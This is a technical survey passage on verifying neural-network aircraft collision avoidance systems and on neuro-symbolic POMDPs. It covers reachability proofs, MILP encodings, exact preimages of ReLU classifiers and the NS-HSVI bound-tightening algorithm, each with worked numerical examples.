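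Their own method divides the VerticalCAS state space into 653,600 cells and uses the verification program Reluval to find every advisory the network might give in each cell. For each of these advisories, it calculates which cells the aircraft could be in one second later. It starts with every cell at $\tau = 40$ and repeats this step past $\tau = 0$ until the set of reachable cells stops changing. If the set never includes an NMAC, none is possible. The set is always somewhat too large, so finding an NMAC in it does not prove that one can happen.

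The proof succeeded for VerticalCAS, with smaller networks trained for an intruder in level flight. Julian and Kochenderfer first assumed that the pilot accelerates at exactly 12.2 ft/s² after an ordinary climb or descend advisory, at exactly 13.4 ft/s² after a strengthened one, and at no more than 3 ft/s² in either direction after "clear of conflict". Under these assumptions, the vertical separation at $\tau = 0$ was at least 390 ft. When they widened every range by 5 ft/s² in each direction, the guaranteed separation fell to 101 ft, which was just enough. At 6 ft/s², the proof failed.

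The extra 5 ft/s² makes this pilot model fairly permissive. It includes every acceleration that the original MDP allowed after a climb or descend advisory, although after "clear of conflict" its limit is 8 ft/s², compared with 10.7 in the MDP. The intruder is much more restricted, because the proof assumes it flies level throughout, while the MDP allows it to accelerate.

The guarantee failed when the pilot responded three seconds late, even with no variation in acceleration. Suppose the intruder is 30 ft above the ownship and the network advises "descend", which is sensible and would pass a check of that state. But the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb, and the ownship gains 55 ft in three seconds from level flight. It is now 25 ft above the intruder, so the network advises "climb" just as the pilot begins to descend. Every advisory directs the ownship away from the intruder,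 but the delay can keep the two aircraft close together until they collide. Such a delay is quite ordinary, since the pilot model that Jeannin and colleagues took from the ACAS X design allows up to five seconds for a first advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the guarantee with a rule that blocks a second reversal.

The horizontal system, HorizontalCAS, was harder to verify, requiring 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, compared with five and a half hours for VerticalCAS. The proof guaranteed a separation of 1,046 ft, but only if both aircraft held their assumed turn rates exactly. Networks retrained to alert more readily could tolerate turn-rate variations of 0.2 degrees per second. The proof also requires the intruder to be slower than the ownship, because an equally fast intruder could chase it, at least within the method's overestimate of the reachable states.

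Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from unsafe states and found the prototype unsafe. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance and an intruder that flies straight. Although these assumptions would limit a proof of safety, they make the finding of danger more convincing because the failure cannot be due to a noisy sensor or a slow pilot.

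### Networks as constraints

The proofs above treat the network as the controller. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) instead treats the advisory as a percept, as the later POMDP does, and uses ordinary rules to determine which accelerations the pilot may then choose.

They translate the whole system into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. One standard way to write a ReLU with input $x$ and output $y$ uses a variable $\delta$ that is either 0 or 1, and a constant $M$ larger than any value that can occur:

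$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le x + M(1-\delta), \qquad y \le M\delta.$$

The constraints force $y = x$ if $\delta = 1$ and $y = 0$ if $\delta = 0$, so the encoding is exact. A solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints and violate the safety property. If none exist, the property holds.

The drawback is the number of these switches. In VCAS[2], a model by Akintunde and colleagues, both aircraft use VerticalCAS, whose networks have 315 ReLUs each. Five seconds of flight therefore require at least 3,150 switches for a single sequence of actions, and the pilots' choices increase the number of sequences. When the intruder started about 50 or 90 ft above the ownship, the solver could check five seconds of flight in under ten seconds. When it started about 10 ft above or 30 ft below, no version of the method could check more than three seconds of flight within an hour.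 The aircraft begin 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so the successful runs cover only a fifth of the approach.

One tested property is that the ownship "has a strategy" to be more than 100 ft from the intruder's altitude after a given number of seconds. The definition lets a pilot act differently in two states that look the same from the cockpit, so the result shows that suitable actions exist, but not that the pilot could identify them. A POMDP policy has to treat identical histories alike, so it can fail where such a strategy succeeds.

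### Two pilots who decide for themselves

Asking whether the ownship can stay safe whatever the intruder does means treating the other pilot as an enemy. In practice both pilots want to avoid a collision, although they may differ on fuel or on how far they trust the advisories. A year before their POMDP paper, Yan, Santos and colleagues modelled this as a game in which both pilots choose at the same time and each has a separate reward (*Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, 2022).

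The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans such that neither pilot gains by changing plan alone. Suppose two aircraft approach at the same altitude, each pilot can climb or descend, and each scores 1 if they separate and 0 if they collide. One pilot climbing while the other descends is an equilibrium, whichever pilot climbs. Each pilot tossing a fair coin is also an equilibrium, but then they collide half the time. A correlated equilibrium adds a shared signal that recommends an action to each pilot, and neither gains by disobeying. Two TCAS units coordinate in a similar way.

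Yan and colleagues look for the equilibrium with the highest total reward among those that remain equilibria from every later state. They run the networks on every state the aircraft can reach, which gives a finite tree of possible futures, and solve it backwards from the end. They prove that choosing the best equilibrium at each step can still give an arbitrarily bad total. To improve the result, they repeatedly re-solve one path through the tree while holding the rest fixed, which ensures that the total never falls. But for the aircraft they report computation times only for the backward method, so the equilibria found for it may not have the highest total reward.

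In a first experiment, both pilots received a reward for altitude separation, and they reached a safe separation sooner than when the intruder worked against the ownship. This is unsurprising, because two pilots with the same reward are cooperating.

The second experiment added fuel and trust in the advisories. The intruder started 50 ft above the ownship, with the aircraft moving apart vertically at 10 ft/s. With two or three seconds left, both pilots always complied, but the two-second case still ended in an NMAC, with a separation of only 82 ft. That is the separation reached if both pilots accelerate apart at 3 ft/s², the most that "clear of conflict" permits in this model. At 11.7 ft/s², the largest acceleration in the model, they would have reached 117 ft. The equilibrium was unsafe because the advisories limited what the pilots could choose.

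With four seconds left, a pilot sometimes ignored the advisory and did not accelerate, and the aircraft finished 199 ft apart. Yan and colleagues connect this with lower fuel consumption, but another possible reason is their reward formula. Up to 200 ft, the formula rewards the pilots for separation and trust and does not penalize fuel use. Beyond 200 ft, it gives no reward and penalizes every acceleration. The best plan is therefore to stop just short of 200 ft, so the 199 ft result seems to come more from the formula than from a judgement about the advisory.

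Four seconds was also close to the practical limit. With uncertain changes in both pilots' trust, the tree had 36,639 states and took 25 minutes to build.

### Exact inputs

Recent work on these networks addresses which inputs a proof should cover. Liu notes in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that verifiers usually let each input vary independently over its full range, although real sensor readings are correlated. A counterexample that no aircraft could encounter means little for certification. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) therefore uses the equations of vertical motion to exclude impossible combinations of VerticalCAS inputs. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) measures how well test scenarios cover the input space,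 again with an intruder that neither climbs nor descends.

Inputs restricted to realistic values can still be wrong. The safety proofs for ACAS X and VerticalCAS assume that the numbers entering the table or network are the true state, and Jeannin and colleagues state that they leave out all sensor noise. The pilots in the game of Yan and colleagues also see the full state, and Yan and colleagues leave games in which pilots see only their percepts for later work. In the earlier climb example, an intruder measured at 100 ft above the ownship is inside the safe region. If it is actually at 125 ft, the same advisory leaves a separation of 86 ft, and the proof does not apply.

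Julian and Kochenderfer also tested the method without assuming that the state is known exactly, allowing the HorizontalCAS position estimate to be wrong by up to 5% of the distance to the intruder (500 ft at a range of 10,000 ft). The network computations took about a hundred times longer and the proof failed. In many cells the network could now advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, whatever it had advised before, so the method could not rule out endless reversals. They expect penalising reversals to fix this. But an error bound allows any error within it at every step, however unlikely, so a sequence of errors that almost never happens is enough to make the proof fail.

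## How is a neural classifier built into a POMDP?

An error bound specifies which measurements are possible, but not how likely each one is. A POMDP adds these probabilities, but the modeler must also specify what the agent perceives in every state. In the neuro-symbolic POMDP (NS-POMDP) of Yan and colleagues, the network itself provides this specification, and explicit rules then determine what the agent can do with the percept.

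### The parts of the model

Their running example is the parking car, which drives around a square with sides of length 4, divided into a 4 × 4 grid of cells, and looks for one of two parking spots, $ps_1$ and $ps_2$. An NS-POMDP consists of an agent and an environment, with these parts:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the parking example |
|---|---|---|
| $Loc$ | local states, the agent's finite memory | the spot the car currently prefers |
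| $Per$ | percepts | the 16 grid cells |
| $S_E$ | environment states, which are continuous | the car's coordinates $(x,y)$ |
| $Act$ | actions | up, down, left, right, park |
| $\Delta_A$ | the actions available for each local state and percept | "park" only if the percept matches the preferred spot |
| $obs_A$ | the perception function, which gives a percept for each local state and environment state | the network |
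| $\delta_A$ | probabilities of the next local state | the car may change its preferred spot |
| $\delta_E$ | probabilities of the next environment state | how the car moves |

The agent's own state is a pair $s_A = (loc, per)$, so the parking agent has 2 × 16 = 32 states. The full state also includes the environment state $s_E$, which the agent never observes.

Every move covers a distance of 1. Moves up and down always work. A move left or right goes straight with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 the car also moves up by 1. If a move would take the car out of the square, the car stays where it is. The published formula for $\delta_E$ omits "park", but presumably a parked car stays where it is.

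Since all moves have length 1 in each direction, the car's position within a cell never changes. A car that starts at $(1.6, 0.4)$ can reach only 16 points, one in each cell. The state space is still infinite because the car may start anywhere.

### One time step

Suppose $ps_1$ is in cell $(1,4)$ and $ps_2$ is in cell $(4,1)$, with the column given first. The car is at $(1.6, 0.4)$, prefers $ps_1$ and has the percept $(2,1)$. One step then goes as follows:

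1. The agent chooses an available action. Its percept does not match the cell of $ps_1$, so it cannot park, and it chooses "right".
2. The agent updates its local state using $\delta_A$. The perceived cell is 3.16 cells from $ps_1$ and 2 cells from $ps_2$. Because the preferred spot is farther away, the car switches to $ps_2$ with probability 0.5.
3. At the same time, the environment changes according to $\delta_E$. The car moves to $(2.6, 0.4)$ with probability 0.8 or to $(2.6, 1.4)$ with probability 0.2.
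4. The network takes the new coordinates and outputs a new percept, which is $(3,1)$ or $(3,2)$ if the label is correct.

The two random changes are independent, so the car switches spots and moves straight with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The decision to switch uses the old percept, so a wrong label can send the car towards the wrong spot one step later.

The new percept depends on both the new local state and the new position. The local state matters in the collision avoidance model, where the previous advisory selects the network, but not in the parking example, where the car always uses the same network. Yan and colleagues also suggest a car that switches to a more accurate sensor as it approaches its spot.

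### Why the agent stores the percept

In an ordinary POMDP, a percept changes only the belief. In an NS-POMDP, it also determines which actions are available and affects the next local state, so the agent has to keep it until the next step. Yan and colleagues consider this extra role the key difference from conventional POMDPs. It adds structure but no expressive power, because they define the semantics of an NS-POMDP by translating it into an ordinary continuous-state POMDP in which the agent observes only its own state $s_A$.

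Storing the percept next to the position would allow combinations that can never occur, such as a car at $(3.5, 3.5)$ with the percept $(1,1)$ when the network labels that point $(4,4)$. A state is *percept compatible* if its stored percept is the one the network gives for its position:

$$per = obs_A(loc, s_E).$$

The POMDP contains only percept-compatible states. Each step ends with a new percept computed from the new position, so a compatible state always leads to another compatible state.

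Parking also depends on the network, because the model allows "park" when the car's percept equals the label that the network gives to the preferred spot. The basic reward is 1,000 for every step in which the two match. A car outside the spot's true cell can therefore earn the full reward if the network gives both positions the same label. In the version with an obstacle, the penalty for hitting it depends instead on the car's true coordinates.

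### From the network's weights to 62 polygons

To solve the model, a program has to know which positions produce each percept. These positions are the percept's preimage, the set of inputs that the network maps to that output. For a ReLU classifier, each preimage is a union of polyhedra (flat-sided regions, or polygons in two dimensions). Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, describe this as an old result. Yan and colleagues compute preimages with the method from Matoba and Fleuret's *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

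The method works backwards from the output. A classifier gives label $i$ when score $i$ is at least as high as every other score, which is a set of linear inequalities. (The final step that turns scores into confidences does not change their order, so the method can skip it.) If a layer computes $z = Wx + c$, then any inequality $Az \le b$ on its output becomes

$$AWx \le b - Ac$$

on its input, which is again linear. For a ReLU layer, the method considers each combination of active and inactive ReLUs separately. Within one combination the layer is linear, so the same calculation applies.

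A cut-down parking network shows how this works. It labels only which half of the square the car is in, "left" or "right", and it has two ReLUs, $u = \max(0, x)$ and $v = \max(0, y-2)$. The score for "left" is always 0, the score for "right" is $u - 0.2v - 2$, and a tie counts as "left". The network therefore outputs "left" when

$$u - 0.2v \le 2.$$

Inside the square, $u$ always equals $x$, but $v$ depends on $y$. If $y \le 2$, then $v = 0$ and the condition is $x \le 2$, which matches the true boundary. If $y > 2$, the condition is $x \le 2 + 0.2(y-2)$, so the boundary leans to the right and reaches $x = 2.4$ at the top of the square. The preimage of "left" consists of the two polygons these conditions define. The true boundary and the leaning one enclose a thin triangle, covering 2.5% of the square, where the car is in the right half but the network always outputs "left".

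The full parking network has 14 ReLUs and 282 weights and biases. Each ReLU switches along a straight line, and 14 lines can divide a plane into at most 106 pieces, so most of the $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs never occur. The exact computation produced 62 polygons, or about four for each of the 16 labels. These polygons form the perception partition, which divides the state space into regions with a single percept each. A tie-breaking rule assigns points on a boundary to the cell at the bottom left.

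These polygons do not combine into the 16 true cells, because Yan and colleagues trained the network on randomly generated data, which brings its boundaries only approximately to the grid lines. The network is not too small to do better. For a car at position $p$, suppose the cell with centre $c$ gets the score

$$c \cdot p - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert c \rVert^2.$$

The cell with the nearest centre then gets the highest score, and this is the cell the car is in. These scores are linear in $p$, so two ReLUs that pass $x$ and $y$ through unchanged would be enough to reproduce the grid exactly.

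A fine grid of boxes would be easier to compute than polygons, but some boxes would always cross a boundary. Matoba and Fleuret measured this for a network that gives horizontal advisories. With 40 divisions in each of three dimensions, at least 5.1% of the 64,000 boxes contained more than one advisory. Using 200 divisions reduced this figure to 1.0% but required 8 million boxes. Yan and colleagues' algorithm cannot use such a grid because every state in a region must have the same percept.

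In the worst case, each additional ReLU doubles the work of computing exact preimages. Yan and colleagues suggest approximating the preimages of larger networks in future work.

### How a percept changes the belief

With emission probabilities of 0 or 1, the Bayes update becomes simpler. After action $a$, new local state $loc'$ and new percept $per'$, the belief for a finite set of possible positions is

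$$b'(s'_E) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{K} \displaystyle\sum_{s_E} \delta_E(s_E,a)(s'_E)\, b(s_E) & \text{if } obs_A(loc', s'_E) = per', \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $K$ rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With infinitely many possible positions, an integral replaces the sum. The percept removes every position outside its region and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The probability of the new local state does not appear, because it depends only on things the agent already knows and is therefore the same for every position.

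Take the cut-down network and a car that is equally likely to be at $(1.2, 2.5)$ or $(1.4, 2.5)$. Both points have the label "left". The car now moves right, with four possible results:

| Start | Movement | New position | Probability | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1.2, 2.5)$ | straight | $(2.2, 2.5)$ | 0.4 | right |
| $(1.2, 2.5)$ | diagonal | $(2.2, 3.5)$ | 0.1 | left |
| $(1.4, 2.5)$ | straight | $(2.4, 2.5)$ | 0.4 | right |
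| $(1.4, 2.5)$ | diagonal | $(2.4, 3.5)$ | 0.1 | right |

If the new percept is "right", $(2.2, 3.5)$ is ruled out, and the other three positions have probabilities of 0.444, 0.444 and 0.111. If the new percept is "left", only $(2.2, 3.5)$ remains, so the car's position is certain. The label "left" is wrong, since the car is in the right half of the square, but it is still informative because the belief update uses the network's actual boundary, including the triangle where the network misclassifies positions.

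This precision depends on the rest of the model being right. Suppose the car actually started at $(1.05, 2.5)$, a position its belief had excluded. A straight move takes it to $(2.05, 2.5)$, where the network outputs "left". The update then gives probability 1 to $(2.2, 3.5)$, one row above the car's true position. An update that allowed for some chance of misclassification would have left the other positions possible.

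### Keeping the regions finite and flat

Planning needs a finer partition than the perception partition. The points $(1.05, 2.5)$ and $(1.2, 2.5)$ have the same percept, but after a straight move to the right, one gives "left" and the other gives "right". A program that looks one step ahead has to separate them, and looking further ahead creates more divisions. The value of a position can therefore vary within a region of the perception partition.

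Yan and colleagues therefore assume that transitions and rewards are piecewise constant. For any division of the state space into finitely many regions, there must be another finite division such that, for each action, all states in one of its regions

- have the same reward, and
- have the same probability of moving into each region of the original division.

The environment's randomness must also come from a choice between finitely many deterministic moves, each piecewise continuous. In the parking example, a move to the right is a random choice between two such moves, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.

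The parking model satisfies the assumption. Every move shifts the car by a fixed amount, so the states that reach a given polygon form the same polygon shifted back, except where the edge of the square blocks the move. The reward for parking depends only on the agent's state. A reward that increased smoothly as the car approached its spot would violate the assumption, because the square could not be divided into finitely many regions with a constant reward in each. A gust of wind whose strength followed a bell-shaped distribution would also violate it, because the gust could have infinitely many effects. A modeller could replace the smooth reward with a stepped one and limit the gust to a few typical strengths, but any guarantee would then apply to the simplified model.

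The assumption does not require the regions to have flat sides. The software does, because it stores each region as a list of linear inequalities. Flat sides survive the vertical motion of an aircraft. If the ownship accelerates at $a$ for one second, the relative altitude $h$, the ownship's climb rate $v_O$ and the remaining time $t$ change to

$$h' = h - (v_O - v_I) - \tfrac{1}{2}a, \qquad v_O' = v_O + a, \qquad t' = t - 1,$$

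where $v_I$ is the intruder's fixed climb rate. These equations are linear once the pilot has chosen $a$, so polyhedra remain polyhedra.

This representation does not work for the turning motion in HorizontalCAS, though it does for the networks, since Matoba and Fleuret computed exact preimages for a network of this kind. Julian and Kochenderfer describe each intruder by its distance, bearing and relative heading, which they update with equations that contain sines, cosines and an arctangent. Suppose an intruder's position is known but its heading could be anything from 0 to 90 degrees. These states form a straight line in the state space. If the intruder flies straight at 185 ft/s, the speed in their model, its possible positions after one second form a quarter circle, which is up to 54 ft from the straight line between its ends.

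A finite list of linear inequalities cannot describe this curve exactly. A program could enclose the curve in a slightly larger polyhedron, but the polyhedron might cross a boundary of the perception partition and so contain states with different percepts.

### A network without random errors

An NS-POMDP thus treats the network as a deterministic function that is known exactly. The agent's perceptual uncertainty arises because different states can produce the same percept, not because the network misclassifies at random. If a car stands still and runs the network again, it gets the same label and learns nothing, whereas a second report from the two-state detector did change the belief.

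Yan and colleagues acknowledge that requiring deterministic perception with discrete outputs is a limitation, but argue that this requirement is "well aligned" with networks for object detection and localisation. The requirement also makes their method possible, because a deterministic ReLU classifier gives them a finite set of polyhedra to compute with.

Their argument is correct about the network's input, since a trained classifier gives the same label every time it receives the same image. But the same position can produce different images, and Scarbro and Mangal call the relationship between position and image "extremely difficult to model directly". The parking example avoids this problem by giving the network the car's true coordinates. A car with those coordinates could work out its cell without a network, so the example is best understood as a model of a localisation system whose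 mistakes depend only on position. It leaves out mistakes caused by glare, rain or a dirty lens.

The definition could formally accommodate some of these mistakes because it allows any deterministic perception function. A modeller could add the lighting to the environment state and redraw it at every step, which is how Bork and colleagues move random observations into the state. But the modeller would still need the exact label for every combination of position and lighting, which nobody has for a camera.

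The model also discards the network's confidence. A car whose cell is classified with confidence 0.51 gets the same percept as one classified with confidence 0.99, although the first car is probably closer to a boundary. Yan and colleagues plan to extend their method to probabilistic perception. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) already keeps this information. Its classifier outputs a probability for each state given an image, and the belief update uses these probabilities directly. If the classifier is exact, the result matches the standard update. For inexact classifiers, the paper proposes two ways of adjusting the update to the classifier's uncertainty, which made the agent more robust to corrupted images in its experiments.

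## How is a policy with a guarantee computed for such a model?

An NS-POMDP describes what the agent perceives and how its environment changes, but does not specify what the agent should do. To determine this, a program calculates how much reward the agent can still expect from each belief, and the policy takes the action with the highest expected total. Yan and colleagues do this with an algorithm that keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable reward and tightens both until the gap between them is small.

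### The Bellman operator over beliefs

Let $V(b)$ be an estimate of the expected discounted reward from belief $b$. Looking one step ahead gives a better estimate:

$$(\mathcal{B}V)(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s_A'} \Pr(s_A' \mid b,a)\; V\big(b^{a,s_A'}\big) \Big].$$

The first sum is the expected immediate reward. The second runs over the agent states $s_A'$ (a local state and a percept) that may follow action $a$, and $b^{a,s_A'}$ is the belief after the Bayes update. This calculation is called the Bellman operator $\mathcal{B}$, and applying it at one belief is called a backup. A round of backups at all beliefs multiplies the largest error in $V$ by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.8$, 31 rounds bring the error below a thousandth of its initial size, whatever the first estimate was. The best achievable value, $V^*$, is the only estimate that another round leaves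 unchanged.

No program can visit all beliefs one by one. Even if the world has only two states, a belief can be any number between 0 and 1. If a car can be anywhere in a square, a belief is a function on the square, and no finite list of numbers can describe every such function. The square could be replaced with a grid of points, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and a grid doesn't follow the network's slanted boundaries.

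### Alpha-functions

The way out is to store the values of plans instead of the values of beliefs. An alpha-function $\alpha$ gives, for every state, the expected reward of following one fixed plan from there. An agent that does not know its state averages $\alpha$ over its belief, and with a set $\Gamma$ of plans to choose from, it can expect

$$V(b) = \max_{\alpha \in \Gamma} \sum_s b(s)\,\alpha(s).$$

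For a continuous belief, an integral replaces the sum. The averaged scores in the earlier QMDP example have the same form, but they assume that the state will soon be visible.

A one-dimensional example will serve for the rest of the method. A car is in a corridor at a position between 0 and 4, and a parking spot occupies the stretch from 2 to 3. The car earns 10 for every step in the spot. The action "move" takes it forward by 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it in place, "wait" always leaves it in place, and so does a move that would hit the end wall. The discount factor is 0.8. Two simple plans then have these alpha-functions:

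| Position | Wait forever | Move once, then wait forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 32 |
| 2 to 3 | 50 | 18 |
| 3 to 4 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting in the spot is worth $10/(1-0.8) = 50$. From a position between 1 and 2, a move reaches the spot with probability 0.8 and the reward starts one step later, so moving and then waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 50 = 32. Under the same plan, a car already in the spot earns 10 now and keeps its place with probability 0.2, which gives 10 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 50 = 18. If the car is equally likely to be at 0.7 or at 1.5, waiting is worth 0 and moving is worth 16.

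Both functions are piecewise constant, meaning that each has one value on each of finitely many regions. Earlier methods for continuous POMDPs built alpha-functions from bell curves, which can only approximate the sharp edges of a classifier's regions. Piecewise-constant functions fit those edges exactly. Because transitions and rewards are also assumed to be piecewise constant, a backup turns a piecewise-constant $\alpha$ into another piecewise-constant function, possibly with different regions. If the transitions also keep the regions' sides flat, a program can store the result as a list of polyhedra with one number each.

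Exact value iteration is still hopeless in practice, because the number of functions explodes. A new plan consists of an action and, for each agent state that might come next, one of the old plans. One round turns $|\Gamma|$ functions into

$$|Act| \times |\Gamma|^{|S_A|}.$$

The parking model has 5 actions and 32 agent states. From a single function, the first round produces 5 functions and the second produces $5^{33}$, about $10^{23}$.

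### Two bounds instead of the exact value

Solvers for large finite POMDPs avoid the explosion by backing up only at selected beliefs. One of them, heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), also keeps lower and upper bounds on $V^*$. Yan and colleagues extend HSVI to NS-POMDPs and call the result NS-HSVI.

The lower bound at a belief is found by averaging each function in a finite set of piecewise-constant alpha-functions over that belief and taking the largest result. The set starts with one constant function, equal to the value of repeating a single action forever in the worst possible state. In the corridor this value is 0. Each backup adds one function, so the bound never falls, and it never exceeds $V^*$.

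The upper bound can't be computed as a maximum over a set of plans, because leaving out a plan can only make the maximum too low. Instead, NS-HSVI stores pairs of a belief $b_i$ and a number $y_i$ that is at least $V^*(b_i)$. It starts with $U = \max R/(1-\gamma)$, which no value can exceed and which is 50 in the corridor. The algorithm then uses the convexity of $V^*$. An agent that is unsure which of two beliefs applies cannot expect more than the weighted average of their values, because knowing which one applies would never reduce its expected reward. In a finite model, every belief is a mixture of beliefs that put all probability on one state, so upper bounds on the values of those beliefs give an upper bound for every other belief.

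In a continuous space there are infinitely many such corner beliefs, and mixtures of a finite collection leave nearly everything uncovered. Yan and colleagues therefore add a charge for the mismatch between the belief in question and the closest mixture:

$$V_{ub}(b) = \min_{\lambda} \Big[ \sum_i \lambda_i y_i + K\Big(b, \sum_i \lambda_i b_i\Big) \Big], \qquad K(b,b') = \frac{U-L}{2} \int |b(s)-b'(s)|\,ds,$$

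where the weights $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and add up to one, and $L = \min R/(1-\gamma)$ is the smallest conceivable value. They prove that $V^*$ never differs by more than $K$ between two beliefs with the same agent state, which makes the charge large enough. In the corridor, $U - L = 50$, so two beliefs that differ in where they place 10% of the probability can differ in value by at most 5.

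However, $K$ does not depend on the distance between positions. Two beliefs that each put all their probability on a single position are as different as possible under $K$, even if the positions are a millimetre apart. A value stored for one is then useless for the other, so the upper bound becomes tight only at beliefs the algorithm visits or mixtures of these.

### Which belief to improve next

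Each iteration simulates one run from the initial belief. At every belief, NS-HSVI picks the action with the highest value under the upper bound. Either the action is as good as its bound, or visiting the beliefs it leads to will lower that bound until another action has a higher one. Choosing by the lower bound could leave a better action unexplored forever.

The algorithm then has to pick one of the agent states that may follow. It takes the one with the largest excess, the gap between the bounds minus a tolerance, weighted by the probability of getting there:

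$$\Pr(s_A' \mid b,a)\,\Big[V_{ub}(b') - V_{lb}(b') - \varepsilon\,\gamma^{-(t+1)}\Big], \qquad b' = b^{a,s_A'},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps taken so far and $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy that the user wants at the start. (The published formula has $\gamma^{t+1}$ here, which does not match the rule for ending a run, so a minus sign has presumably gone missing.) The tolerance grows with depth because discounting shrinks the influence of later gaps. A gap of $\varepsilon\gamma^{-t}$ after $t$ steps contributes at most $\varepsilon$ at the start, and the run ends when it reaches a belief with a gap that small. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, even a gap of 5,000 is acceptable 70 steps ahead.

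In each run, NS-HSVI updates both bounds at every belief it visits, then updates them again in reverse order so that improvements at later beliefs reach the earlier ones. It repeats these runs until the gap between the bounds at the initial belief is at most $\varepsilon$. To speed up the computation, it keeps a new alpha-function only if doing so strictly raises the lower bound at the belief where the backup took place.

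### One backup by hand

When NS-HSVI performs a backup at a belief, it computes a value for every state in each region of the perception partition to which the belief gives positive probability, rather than a single number for the belief. It assigns the trivial value $L$ to all other states. It can do this in finitely many steps by treating whole regions at once.

Suppose the corridor car's network outputs "short" up to position 2.2 and "far" beyond it, although its designers wanted the boundary at 2, where the spot begins. The car's percept is "short", and it is equally likely to be at 0.7 or 1.5. The lower bound consists of the two plans in the table above.

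The best action is "move". If the next percept is "far", the car must be at 2.5, and the better of the two plans is to wait. If it is "short", the car is at 0.7, 1.5 or 1.7, and moving once more is better. With these choices fixed, the backup takes the region from 0 to 2.2 through four operations (endpoints do not matter here):

1. *Image.* A successful move shifts the region to 1–3.2, and a failed one leaves it at 0–2.2. The network's boundary cuts the shifted region at 2.2.
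2. *Split.* The algorithm cuts each piece wherever the value of its follow-up plan changes. This adds cuts at 2 and 3 to the shifted region, and at 1 and 2 to the unshifted one.
3. *Preimage.* It traces every piece back to the positions the car came from. The shifted pieces 1–2, 2–2.2, 2.2–3 and 3–3.2 come from 0–1, 1–1.2, 1.2–2 and 2–2.2.
4. *Product.* It lays all the cuts on top of each other, including the change in reward at 2, and obtains four pieces: 0–1, 1–1.2, 1.2–2 and 2–2.2.

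All positions within a piece now have the same value, so one calculation per piece is enough:

| Start | Next percept and value if the move works | Next percept and value if it fails | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | short, 32 | short, 0 | 0.8 × (0.8 × 32 + 0.2 × 0) = 20.48 |
| 1 to 1.2 | short, 18 | short, 32 | 0.8 × (0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 32) = 16.64 |
| 1.2 to 2 | far, 50 | short, 32 | 0.8 × (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 32) = 37.12 |
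| 2 to 2.2 | far, 0 | short, 18 | 10 + 0.8 × (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 18) = 12.88 |

The value is low between 1 and 1.2 because the network's boundary is misplaced. A car that starts there usually arrives in the first part of the parking spot, receives the label "short" and tries to move on. The calculation includes this mistake because it uses the network's actual boundary.

At the car's belief, the new function averages (20.48 + 37.12)/2 = 28.8, up from 16. If the upper bound is still 50 everywhere, a backup lowers it to 0.8 × 50 = 40 at this belief. One update therefore reduces the gap between the bounds from 34 to 11.2.

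In two or three dimensions the pieces are polygons or polyhedra, and the same four operations require intersecting many of them. Each backup can cut the pieces further, so the alpha-functions become finer as the computation proceeds.

### What the theorem guarantees

Yan and colleagues prove that NS-HSVI stops after finitely many steps for every $\varepsilon > 0$. When it stops, $V^*$ at the initial belief $b_0$ lies between the two bounds, which differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The policy comes from the lower bound: at each belief, the agent looks one step ahead, uses $V_{lb}$ for whatever follows and takes the best action. If $\hat\sigma$ is this policy and $Y$ the discounted reward of a run, then

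$$V^*(b_0) - \mathbb{E}^{\hat\sigma}_{b_0}[Y] \;\le\; V_{ub}(b_0) - V_{lb}(b_0) \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

Therefore, no policy can beat this one by more than $\varepsilon$ from the initial belief. From another starting belief, the policy's expected reward is still at least the lower bound at that belief, but that bound may be loose.

The theorem gives no upper bound on the running time. For finite POMDPs, a formula gives the largest number of iterations HSVI can need. Yan and colleagues consider such a bound difficult to derive here because the number of points to update depends on the initial belief and changes as the algorithm runs. The theorem also assumes exact calculations, but the implementation solves its linear programs with Gurobi, which uses rounded numbers. The resulting error is probably negligible compared with the accuracies Yan and colleagues ask for.

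The lower bound can also say something about safety if the rewards are simple enough. Suppose the only non-zero reward is a penalty of $C$ for a collision, and a collision can happen only within the first $N$ steps. Every collision then costs at least $C\gamma^N$ after discounting, so

$$\Pr(\text{collision}) \le \frac{-V_{lb}(b_0)}{C\,\gamma^N}.$$

With $C = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.75$, $N = 10$ and a lower bound of −0.5, the probability of a collision is at most 0.9%. Without discounting, the limit would be 0.05%, so discounting makes it about 18 times looser. If the model also rewards reaching a goal, rewards from good runs can offset penalties from bad ones, and this calculation no longer works.

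### Particles or regions

To run the algorithm, a program has to store the beliefs themselves. Yan and colleagues implement two ways of doing so.

A particle-based belief is a finite list of exact states with weights, such as the car being at 0.7 or 1.5. To update it, the program moves each particle in every possible way, multiplies its weight by the probability of the move, deletes particles whose percept doesn't match the observed one, and rescales the remaining weights. Averages over these beliefs are short sums. For the upper bound, the program replaces $K$ with a larger penalty based on the biggest difference at any one particle, which turns the minimisation into a linear program. The convergence theorem holds for every particle-based initial belief.

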